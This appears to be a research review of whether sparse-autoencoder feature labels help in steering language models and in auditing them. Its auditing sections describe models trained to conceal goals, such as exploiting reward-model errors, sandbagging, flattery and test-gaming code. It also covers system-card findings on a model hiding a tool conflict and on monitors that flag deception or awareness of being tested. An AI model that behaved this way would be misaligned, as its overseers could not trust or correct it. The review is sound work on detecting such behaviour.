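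In the SAE part of the benchmark, the concept is a feature's existing label and the method steers with that feature, so this part tests fairly directly whether steering does what the label says. The table shows the scores that Arad and colleagues reprinted for the instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 9B, along with their own results.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
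| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Prompting means telling the model in words to include the concept. LoRA and LoReFT train small additions to the model, and ReFT-r1 learns a direction from examples. DiffMean is the simplest of the trained methods. It takes the average activations on text with the concept, subtracts the average on text without it, and steers along the difference.

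SAE features did worst in the original comparison, with an average score of 0.191. Many of the answers must have scored zero. If the nonzero scores were all 1.5, for example, only about one answer in eight would have scored above zero.

Some of those zeros may be errors by the judge, GPT-4o mini. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found several answers that got a concept rating of 0 even though they matched the concept or came close. They also had a small group of Danish students rate some of the texts. The students tended to give higher ratings than GPT-4o mini, but the trial didn't clearly show that the judge favours one steering method over another.

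### Does selection explain the poor scores?

Arad and colleagues argue that the original result was poor because it included features that detect a concept in the input but have little effect on the output. When they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, the average rose to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. They call this nearly a threefold improvement.

That comparison uses the original scores as its baseline. Compared with Arad and colleagues' own run before selection, the scores rose by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31, where about three-quarters of the total improvement was present before they removed any features. They suggest that a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge could explain this. If two runs of what is meant to be the same test can give 0.140 and 0.387, small differences between papers' scores mean little.

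Selected SAE features also reach 90.7% of LoRA's score at layer 20 and 87% of ReFT-r1's, which was higher. The paper describes the 90.7% as their share of the best comparable method's score.

A bigger problem is that the other methods' averages include all the concepts, while the average for selected features includes only concepts whose features passed the threshold. In Arad and colleagues' earlier sample from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 already removed about 60% of features. A user who wants to steer towards a particular concept can't replace it with another whose feature has a higher output score. A fairer comparison would either run every method on only the remaining concepts or count each removed concept as a failure for the SAE.

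Selection is still useful to that user as a warning. Computing the output score takes a single run of the model and no examples of the concept, so someone who finds a feature with a perfect label but an output score of zero can look for another before spending time on steering.

### Ninety SAEs

None of these comparisons shows whether a label's automated score predicts anything about steering. Wang and colleagues studied this question for whole SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs across three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), five types of SAE and six levels of sparsity (the number of features active on a typical token). Each SAE had about 16,000 features.

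For each SAE, Wang and colleagues averaged two scores over 100 random features. The first was the label's accuracy on SAEBench's detection-style test, which uses 14 short passages. The second was the *AxBench* steering score, with ten instructions per feature, six steering factors and GPT-4o mini as the judge.

They then compared the SAEs two at a time and checked whether the one with the better labels also steered better. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs in which it did minus the share in which it didn't, adjusted for ties. It was 0.298 over all 4,005 pairs (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

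So there is a real association, but a weak one. It also varied with sparsity:

| Active features per token (approx.) | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.85 |

Only the sparsest group's correlation is clearly different from zero. Each row has 15 SAEs, five from each of the three models, so some of a row's correlation could come from differences between models. But the correlation was also positive within each model, from 0.22 for Gemma 2 2B to 0.46 for Qwen. Four of the five SAE types had correlations between 0.32 and 0.42. The fifth, the gated SAE, had a correlation of −0.20, which could easily be due to chance.

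Even the overall figure may overstate how much good labels help with steering, because both scores depend on the same labels. The judge rates each answer against the feature's automated label. One such label, "terms related to sports, programming, or specific keywords from various contexts", is too vague to help either the scorer or the judge much. Vague labels could therefore lower both of an SAE's scores, even if its features have strong and consistent effects.

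### What the correlation doesn't say about a single label

Wang and colleagues' unit is the SAE, not the feature. Their result concerns someone choosing between SAEs, and doesn't directly show whether a feature with a better-scored label steers better than another feature in the same SAE. The two relationships can even have opposite signs, as in this invented example:

| | Label score | Steering score |
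|---|---|---|
| SAE A, feature 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| SAE A, feature 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| **SAE A, average** | **0.85** | **0.20** |
| SAE B, feature 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| SAE B, feature 2 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| **SAE B, average** | **0.75** | **0.10** |

SAE A has better labels and steers better, but within each SAE the feature with the better label steers worse. Wang and colleagues have both scores for 9,000 features, so they could calculate the correlation within each SAE without more experiments.

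The closest evidence on single features comes from Paulo and colleagues' intervention score for effects on the output. Arad and colleagues report that this score had a weak negative correlation with scores based on activating inputs. The correlation is consistent with the finding that features rarely have high input and output scores at once, but it isn't a test of whether steering a feature produces the concept in its label.

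Wang and colleagues also looked at what happens after selecting features that steer well. Their selection method measures how much a feature changes the model's confidence in its next token. With the settings they used, confidence is the negative logarithm of the top token's probability:

C = −log p

If turning up a feature raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.9, C falls from 1.61 to 0.11, a change of −1.50. Wang and colleagues favour features that change C the most in either direction. The measure does not take the label into account, since it depends on how much the prediction changes and not on what the model predicts instead.

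| Selection method | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports that the new method beats the output score by an average of 52.52%, but the averages in its table give improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% overall. The larger figure seems to come from subtracting the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. Part of the improvement may also be luck, because the researchers tried several groups of features for each SAE, some very small, and kept the group that steered best.

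The correlation between label scores and the percentage gain in steering score from selection was −0.069, with a confidence interval from −0.202 to 0.067. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer well. But the near-zero correlation shows only that SAEs with better labels don't gain a larger percentage from selection, and they could still steer better afterwards. For example, if selection raises one SAE's score from 0.1 to 0.2 and another's from 0.2 to 0.4, both gain 100%, but the second still scores twice as high.

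### A label that holds at one strength

A steering score averages over many features and uses one chosen strength for each. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) looked at a few features in much more detail. They argue that researchers usually check a label by steering with one feature at one typical strength, which is a single cell in a larger grid. Other cells use different strengths, several features at once, or random directions for comparison.

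One feature of Qwen3-1.7B had the label "AI self-disclaimer", based on the text that activates it most. Without steering, the model included such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Turning the feature up made disclaimers rarer, the opposite of what a reader of the label would expect, and at the highest strength they disappeared. At half that strength, the model often answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead.

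A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B matched its label better, because the model produced fewer disclaimers when the researchers suppressed it. But the model also started to speak as a collective "we", which the label gave no reason to expect.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that only a minority of Qwen's answers in the philosophical voice were fully coherent. For another Qwen feature, an apparent change of voice was actually the model breaking down. Common automatic checks, which test for loops and unusual lengths, flagged no broken text in some cases where word variety had fallen to a third of its normal level. The Gemma result passed all of the researchers' checks.

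The study also can't show how common such changes are, because Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose its features from those linked to one kind of behaviour, the narrow vocabulary that small models use when answering introspective questions. A planned search through the top 50 such features in Qwen found no other coherent change of voice. They attribute this to the text already being broken at the strengths where the voice changes, so the result doesn't mean that such changes are rare.

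Suppressing several features together also had an effect you wouldn't expect from their labels. The researchers took three Qwen features with labels about the philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. With any one of them suppressed, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup. When the researchers suppressed all three at half the maximum strength, the recipe was still grammatical but had placeholders instead of ingredients and steps. A strict check found placeholders in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers pushed the activations about as far in random directions.

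### Side effects and fragile demonstrations

Steering also affected unrelated tasks in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, when Anthropic tested features related to social bias. Turning up a feature labelled "Neutrality and impartiality" lowered the model's score on a standard test of bias, as the label suggests. But the effects of steering with a feature sometimes didn't match the text that activates it. Steering worked without much damage to the model's general abilities only within a moderate range of strengths.

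Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's main demonstrations with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They succeeded with basic examples, but found that steering was sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context. They also had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes. As the title suggests, part of the problem is which inputs activate a feature. A feature that fires on both coffee and coffins may respond to spelling as well as meaning, like the "cat" feature in *SAEScientist-Bench* that fired on "Catalytic converter".

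Like Barez and colleagues, Ronge and colleagues expect a feature for a human concept to activate on that concept and to affect how it appears in the output. Researchers have often used steering demonstrations as evidence for the second condition. Ronge and colleagues consider this a lot to base on demonstrations that depend so much on the settings.

A successful steering demonstration may fit the feature's label only loosely. In one of Anthropic's examples, researchers set a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its highest activation and asked Claude for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store. Claude's answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". The new answer is clearly related to the label, but a reader who knew only the label might equally have expected Claude to suggest taking a bus.

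### Can better selection or better labels close the gap?

The most favourable results for SAEs come from Jørgensen and Hansen, who replaced automated labels with existing human-written tags. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and its SAEs. They then matched each feature to the tag, such as "baseball", that best fit the posts on which the feature fired often. After removing rare tags and features with low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

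For several forums, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but not as well as prompting. Some of the improvement probably comes from easier concepts, because prompting also scored higher with the simple tags than with Neuronpedia's labels. But easier concepts can't account for all of the improvement, because the gap between SAE features and prompting almost disappeared on the concept rating alone.

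Their most informative result is that leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. The rest of their selection method depends on when a feature fires, so input-side evidence apparently helps find features that steer. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both used Neuronpedia's labels. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues, who concluded that activations do little to predict steering.

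The two results may be compatible. Jørgensen and Hansen picked the closest matches from a huge number of possible pairs, in SAEs with 131,000 features, and tested only layers 17 and 32. Arad and colleagues' input score measures whether the exact tokens on which a feature fires are the ones its direction promotes. A feature that fires throughout posts about baseball could get a low input score and still push the model towards baseball. Firing across a whole topic may predict a feature's steering effect better than firing on one word does, because the model can stay on a topic in its answer but rarely needs to repeat the last word.

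However, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several steering methods and tasks and found that the features whose activity most closely followed a behaviour weren't the best set to steer with. Other features often worked about as well if their directions were similar to that of a linear probe for the behaviour. The paper links this to feature splitting, which also makes label searches miss relevant features.

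So better feature selection narrows the gap in steering performance, but it helps less with labels, because a feature can pass a test of its effect while its label describes something else. Output-based labels address this mismatch directly, but they were still often uninformative in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests, and they can only describe effects that appear in individual tokens. Neither approach handles a label that is right at one steering strength and wrong at another.

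Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Performance Gap* that feature steering substantially reduced a model's performance even when it succeeded in controlling the target behaviour. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and doubt that it is much use in finished products. They think it is more valuable as a research tool, because it can test whether a label is correct without relying on the text used to write the label.

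Asking the model to mention baseball works best in these comparisons if that is all someone wants. Someone with another reason to steer can use the label to find a candidate feature, then check its effect at several strengths and on a few unrelated prompts. This check takes minutes for one feature and is needed even when the label has a perfect detection score.

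## Do labels help investigators find hidden or unwanted behaviour?

An auditor often doesn't know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is, whereas someone who steers a model has already decided which behaviour to change. In auditing games, investigators look for a behaviour that other researchers trained into a model, so there is a known answer to check their findings against.

### Human investigators

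In 2025, Samuel Marks and other researchers at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four teams of people looked for a language model's hidden goal. The goal concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused the game in 2026, explain that the model was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 and that part of its training text described an invented Oxford study of 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from a harmless liking for chocolate in recipes to a harmful dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide the reason. To win, an investigator has to go beyond noticing the model's odd habits and discover that it has learned they exploit errors in reward models.

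*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. But a result from four teams can't show how much labelled features contribute. Teams differ in skill, and a team that combines several tools may find the answer with any of them. A team also can't repeat the task without the labels, because it already knows the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes at this task relied crucially on access to the model's training data, so labelled features were probably not enough on their own.

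*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with models that deliberately did badly on tests. The investigators didn't use SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too much time. Labels might have helped, since Sheshadri and colleagues report that questioning alone wasn't enough to identify these models.

After the game, Taylor and colleagues looked at the features that fired most in two of the sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak. Some were for programming errors, hedging and refusal, which tended to appear less in the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. More of the ordinary model's top features concerned step-by-step reasoning. Investigators might have taken this difference as evidence of sandbagging, but Taylor and colleagues remain divided on how useful SAEs would have been.

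Such features seem like stronger evidence to someone who already knows the answer. Features for errors and hedging could also activate in an honest model when a test is difficult for it. Oak's top features also included some for behaviours that served as distractions. A fairer test would give feature lists from honest and sandbagging models to people who don't know which is which.

### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

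People have had clearer success with a smaller task. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors' biographies from nurses' biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could do well by relying on gender. They then tested it on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

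Their method, SHIFT, starts by finding the features the classifier depends on. For a biography x with the correct answer y, a feature's effect is the increase in the classifier's loss when the researchers set that feature to zero:

effect = log P(y | x) − log P(y | x, feature set to 0)

If switching off a feature lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.6, the effect is log(0.9 / 0.6), or about 0.41. Switching off every feature in turn would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how quickly the loss changes as a feature's activation changes. This gave them 67 features.

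Gender and profession always coincide in the training set, so the effects can't separate one from the other, and someone has to decide what each feature represents. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the task and switched them off. These included features that promote words associated with women in biographies of women.

| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
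|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons removed with help from the balanced set | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed with help from the balanced set | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

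A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% in the gender column. The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups.

SHIFT closed about 86% of the gap in profession accuracy between the original classifier and one trained on balanced data, and retraining on the same biased biographies closed the rest. The concept bottleneck, a classifier that sees only how closely a text matches a set of chosen concepts, did worse. Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

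The most informative comparison is with features chosen automatically. The researchers used the gender information in the balanced set to find and remove the 55 features that contributed most to recognising gender. Average accuracy was the same as when people chose the features, but accuracy for the worst group was 13 points lower. So human judgement did at least as well as a method that used data SHIFT doesn't need.

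However, Marks and colleagues didn't base that judgement on automated labels. For each feature, they looked at the text and tokens that activated it most, and at the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they removed it. SHIFT is therefore good evidence that people can use features, but weaker evidence that they can use labels. A person can read the examples for all 67 features, but labels would matter more if there were thousands.

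The judges had also built the biased data set, so they presumably knew that the classifier had picked up on gender. An ordinary user might not know this, and SHIFT is supposed to work when nobody knows which cue the classifier has picked up. A study of labels could give the same 67 features to people who don't know the cue, showing some people only labels and others only examples.

### Agents in the same auditing game

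Language models can play an auditing game many times without remembering earlier attempts, which makes controlled comparisons possible. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the reward-model game to an agent that could question the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent won 13% of the time.

The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When Bricken and colleagues ran many agents in parallel and had an outer process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. This doesn't mean that any one agent investigated better, because five independent attempts at a 13% success rate would include at least one success about half the time. The outer process still has to select the right answer from among the wrong ones.

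Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning. In one example run, the agent used interpretability to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents about reward models, but failed with an SAE trained on text that left those documents out. The successful SAE may therefore have been a complicated way to search the training data. Training it requires access to that data, and anyone with access can search the data directly.

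Bricken and colleagues developed and tested their agent on the same game, so its success rate may overstate how well it would do on other models. They also warn against assuming that whatever helps an agent would help a person. For example, agents had trouble keeping track of a long investigation in ways that people wouldn't.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* extends the test to 56 target models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, and 14 hidden behaviours, including flattering the user, inventing citations, opposing AI regulation and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into four models, two using example conversations and two using documents that described the behaviour. They then trained both models in each pair to conceal the behaviour, one more strongly than the other.

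The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In every condition it could converse normally with the target, and in most it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten predictions about the hidden behaviour, and a language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran this 16 times for each target and tool, or 896 times per tool.

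| What the investigator had besides conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Best tool, which sends the target many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Two other tools that send many varied prompts | 53.2%, 51.6% |
| The same three questioning techniques, with the investigator writing the prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
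| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

With 896 runs, the sampling error on each figure is about 3 points either way for these targets, and would be larger for new behaviours. The best tool's lead of 22.5 points is far larger than that. Its advantage came mostly from a second language model that wrote the prompts, since the same techniques didn't help when the investigator had to write its own prompts.

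SAE features, one of five tools that read or changed the target's activations, gave little benefit on any type of target. With milder concealment training, the five tools on average raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but hardly changed it for models trained on conversations. With stronger concealment training, the tools lowered it by an average of 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations.

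An earlier account by Sheshadri and colleagues, from March 2026, gives a default rate of about 37%. The researchers found an error in the data for the stronger concealment training, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments, which probably explains the difference. The main conclusions are the same in both versions.

### Filtering features by their labels

The SAE tool gave the investigator a fixed list of features. To make it, Sheshadri and colleagues ran the target on 50 general questions and recorded the 50 most active layer-50 features at each token, along with Goodfire's existing labels. This produced far too much text for an agent to use, so Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered it in two steps.

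It first discarded features that seemed to concern syntax or other low-level patterns. It then scored each token on whether its features had a common theme, and dropped tokens that scored below 0.4. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this threshold after testing values on 12 of the targets, because lower thresholds let in too much noise and higher ones removed too many tokens.

Labels therefore affected the result before the investigator saw anything. If a relevant feature's label made it sound like a punctuation feature, the filter would probably remove it. The theme filter could also remove an important feature that happened to fire among unrelated ones.

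The investigator couldn't apply the SAE to its own questions either. A behaviour that appears only in special circumstances may not activate any revealing feature on 50 general questions. The SAE was also made for the ordinary Llama model, so it may have no feature for something a target learned later. Similarly, the SAE trained without the invented documents did not help Bricken and colleagues' agents. *AuditBench* therefore tests only one way of presenting labelled features. An investigator who could search labels and check features on new prompts might do better.

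The tool did help with one target, a model that had learned from documents to criticise AI regulation. The investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools and in 8 with SAE features. Labels about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed the bias.

This is a useful illustration, but it doesn't show that such successes are common. If the tool makes no difference, a difference as large as 1 against 8 has a probability of about 0.015, so chance could produce perhaps one such difference among 56 targets. The content of the labels makes luck a less likely explanation here. But this target was among the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues used to choose the filter's threshold, which may have favoured the SAE. Three other tools still did better on this target, succeeding in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

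### Why didn't good evidence lead to the right answer?

Before running the full investigations, Sheshadri and colleagues checked what each tool could reveal on its own. In one check, a language model read the tool's output and made ten predictions without questioning the target. In another, a language model that knew the hidden behaviour judged whether each piece of output would help someone find it. Tools that did well on these checks often failed to help the investigator, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three reasons for it:

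- **The investigator doesn't use the tool enough.** It never used one of the questioning tools in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Tools that generate many prompts at once partly solve this problem.
- **Noise distracts it.** Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those without them, and half of them spent those questions on ideas taken from the summaries. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries, but their success with a bias about animal welfare fell from 60 runs to 37.
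- **It doesn't turn the evidence into the right hypothesis.** One target cheated on programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. Its SAE features included one labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but investigators went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

The programming case is the most relevant to labels. The label pointed to the right subject, and a language model that knew the answer could easily have counted it as evidence. But the label would also fit an honest model that is good at programming contests. To get from the label to the hidden behaviour, the investigator had to think of cheating as a possibility and then set a problem that would reveal it.

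For SAEs, the gap may be partly due to a difference between the tests. The checks used features from a single question about the model's goal, while the investigator received features from all 50 questions and had more irrelevant labels to read. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that long lists are themselves a problem, because the investigator has to choose the relevant features without knowing what it is looking for.

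Readers on LessWrong disagreed about how much *AuditBench* counts against interpretability in general. One had expected concealment training, which targets only what a model says, to do less damage to tools that read activations, and called the result a "meaningful negative update". Another agreed that current tools don't beat questioning, but thought much better ones could still exist.

The training may have had this effect because an investigator usually checks a lead by questioning the target. A label can suggest that the target has views on regulation, but if the target then gives careful answers, the investigator may drop the idea. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that their targets might be unusually easy for interpretability tools, because narrow training tends to change a small and readable part of a model, while a behaviour that emerges in ordinary training could be more diffuse.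 SAE features didn't help much even with this possible advantage.

### A stronger investigator

A more capable investigator might not share Haiku 4.5's difficulty in using evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested SAE features with a stronger investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in the reward-model game. The game differs from *AuditBench* in having a single target and different tools, so it isn't a direct repeat.

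It also compares them with natural language autoencoders, which write a new description for each activation instead of reusing a fixed label for each feature. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both tools on general text that didn't include the invented documents. They then gave the investigator different combinations of tools and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade the investigator's reports.

SAE features didn't reliably raise the success rate in any combination. The labels described individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. An investigator can't fully make up for a missing concept by reasoning better, so the SAE itself was probably a large part of the problem.

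With the natural language autoencoder, the investigator could succeed without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the investigator got the model to show one of its habits and then read the descriptions of the model's activations, some of which referred to the habit as a known bias of reward models. The tool also helped when the investigator could search all the training data. But it didn't help the investigator find significantly more of the habits themselves.

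Investigators needed neither tool when they searched the right data. Those who had only the early training text, which contained the invented documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. They did better than investigators with all the data, who tended to look in the later training data because they expected the problem to come from there. For investigators with only the early text, the natural language autoencoder gave no benefit and was almost a distraction.

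The two tools differ in more than whether they produce labels or longer descriptions. A natural language autoencoder starts as a copy of the model under investigation, so unlike an SAE, it already contains some information about the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained both tools at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models, so an auditor without that earlier work could have chosen the wrong layer and missed the answer.

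The grading may also have affected the results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought an earlier version of the grader gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until its grades agreed with theirs, then used that version for every run. The change could favour interpretability tools over searching the data, but it shouldn't favour one interpretability tool over the other.

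This result is more positive than that of Karvonen and colleagues' prediction test, where neither tool helped. It fits their suggestion that such tools do better when the cause isn't visible in the conversation.

### Audits of models before release

Developers describe their safety tests in the system cards they publish with new models. The cases in these reports involve real models, but they rarely show what investigators would have found without a particular tool.

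Bricken and colleagues credit an agent with finding behaviours described in the 2025 system card for the Claude 4 models. The agent found them by questioning the models in hundreds of parallel conversations, so its findings aren't evidence that labels help investigators.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 says the company "experimented with" SAE features as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. Anthropic also tried activation oracles and attribution graphs (diagrams that estimate how features contribute to an answer).

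Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one case from that audit in which features were useful. Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, because a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question and later outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The investigators used the features to check a hypothesis they already had.

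Descriptions of activations also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the other language, often well before the model used it. This led researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question was in English but the answer was still in the original language.

Finding the faulty data is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation alone. But it doesn't show that the descriptions were necessary, since older Claude models could often guess the cause in the four cases Karvonen and colleagues examined.

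Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview seems to describe a more direct use of labels. According to *Section 4b*, part of an unofficial summary of the card, an automated process chose SAE features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking, distress and awareness of being tested, then periodically checked samples of the model's training transcripts for them. *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the summary, adds that the process flagged transcripts in which a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile. These included cases of manipulation and attempts to get around security.

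This use of labels suits the problem because nobody can read every training transcript. But for each feature, a 99th-percentile threshold flags about 1% of the transcripts used to set it, even if none of them contains a problem. The usefulness of the process depends on how many flagged transcripts contain a real problem, and on whether a keyword search or a language model reading the text would find the same ones. Features with low sensitivity would also miss some problems.

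Labels for such features are easy to overinterpret. One feature in the summary, labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", fired on words such as "dishonest" when Mythos Preview proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. The label could help a reviewer find the transcript, but it doesn't show that the model felt guilty or that the feature influenced what it did.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked more systematically whether descriptions of activations can detect a model's awareness of being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, generated a description of the activation at each token, and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its answers.

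The comparison with ordinary use matters because the rule has 50 chances to raise a false alarm on each response. If only one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, the rule would flag about 5% of responses. It flagged two of 50 coding sessions from ordinary use, and both were about designing evaluations. More realistic test prompts lowered the flagging rate or left it unchanged, and steering the model towards or away from awareness of tests moved the rate in the expected direction.

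These checks support using the measure to compare groups of responses, but it can miss obvious cases. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model openly said it might be in a test in more responses than the measure flagged. Fifty tokens are a small part of a long response, and even descriptions of tokens next to such a statement often didn't mention it.

Developers could make the cases in system cards more informative by recording which tool produced each lead, how many leads turned out to be false, and how long investigators spent on them. They could also have a second team investigate the same model without labels, before either team knows what the other has found.
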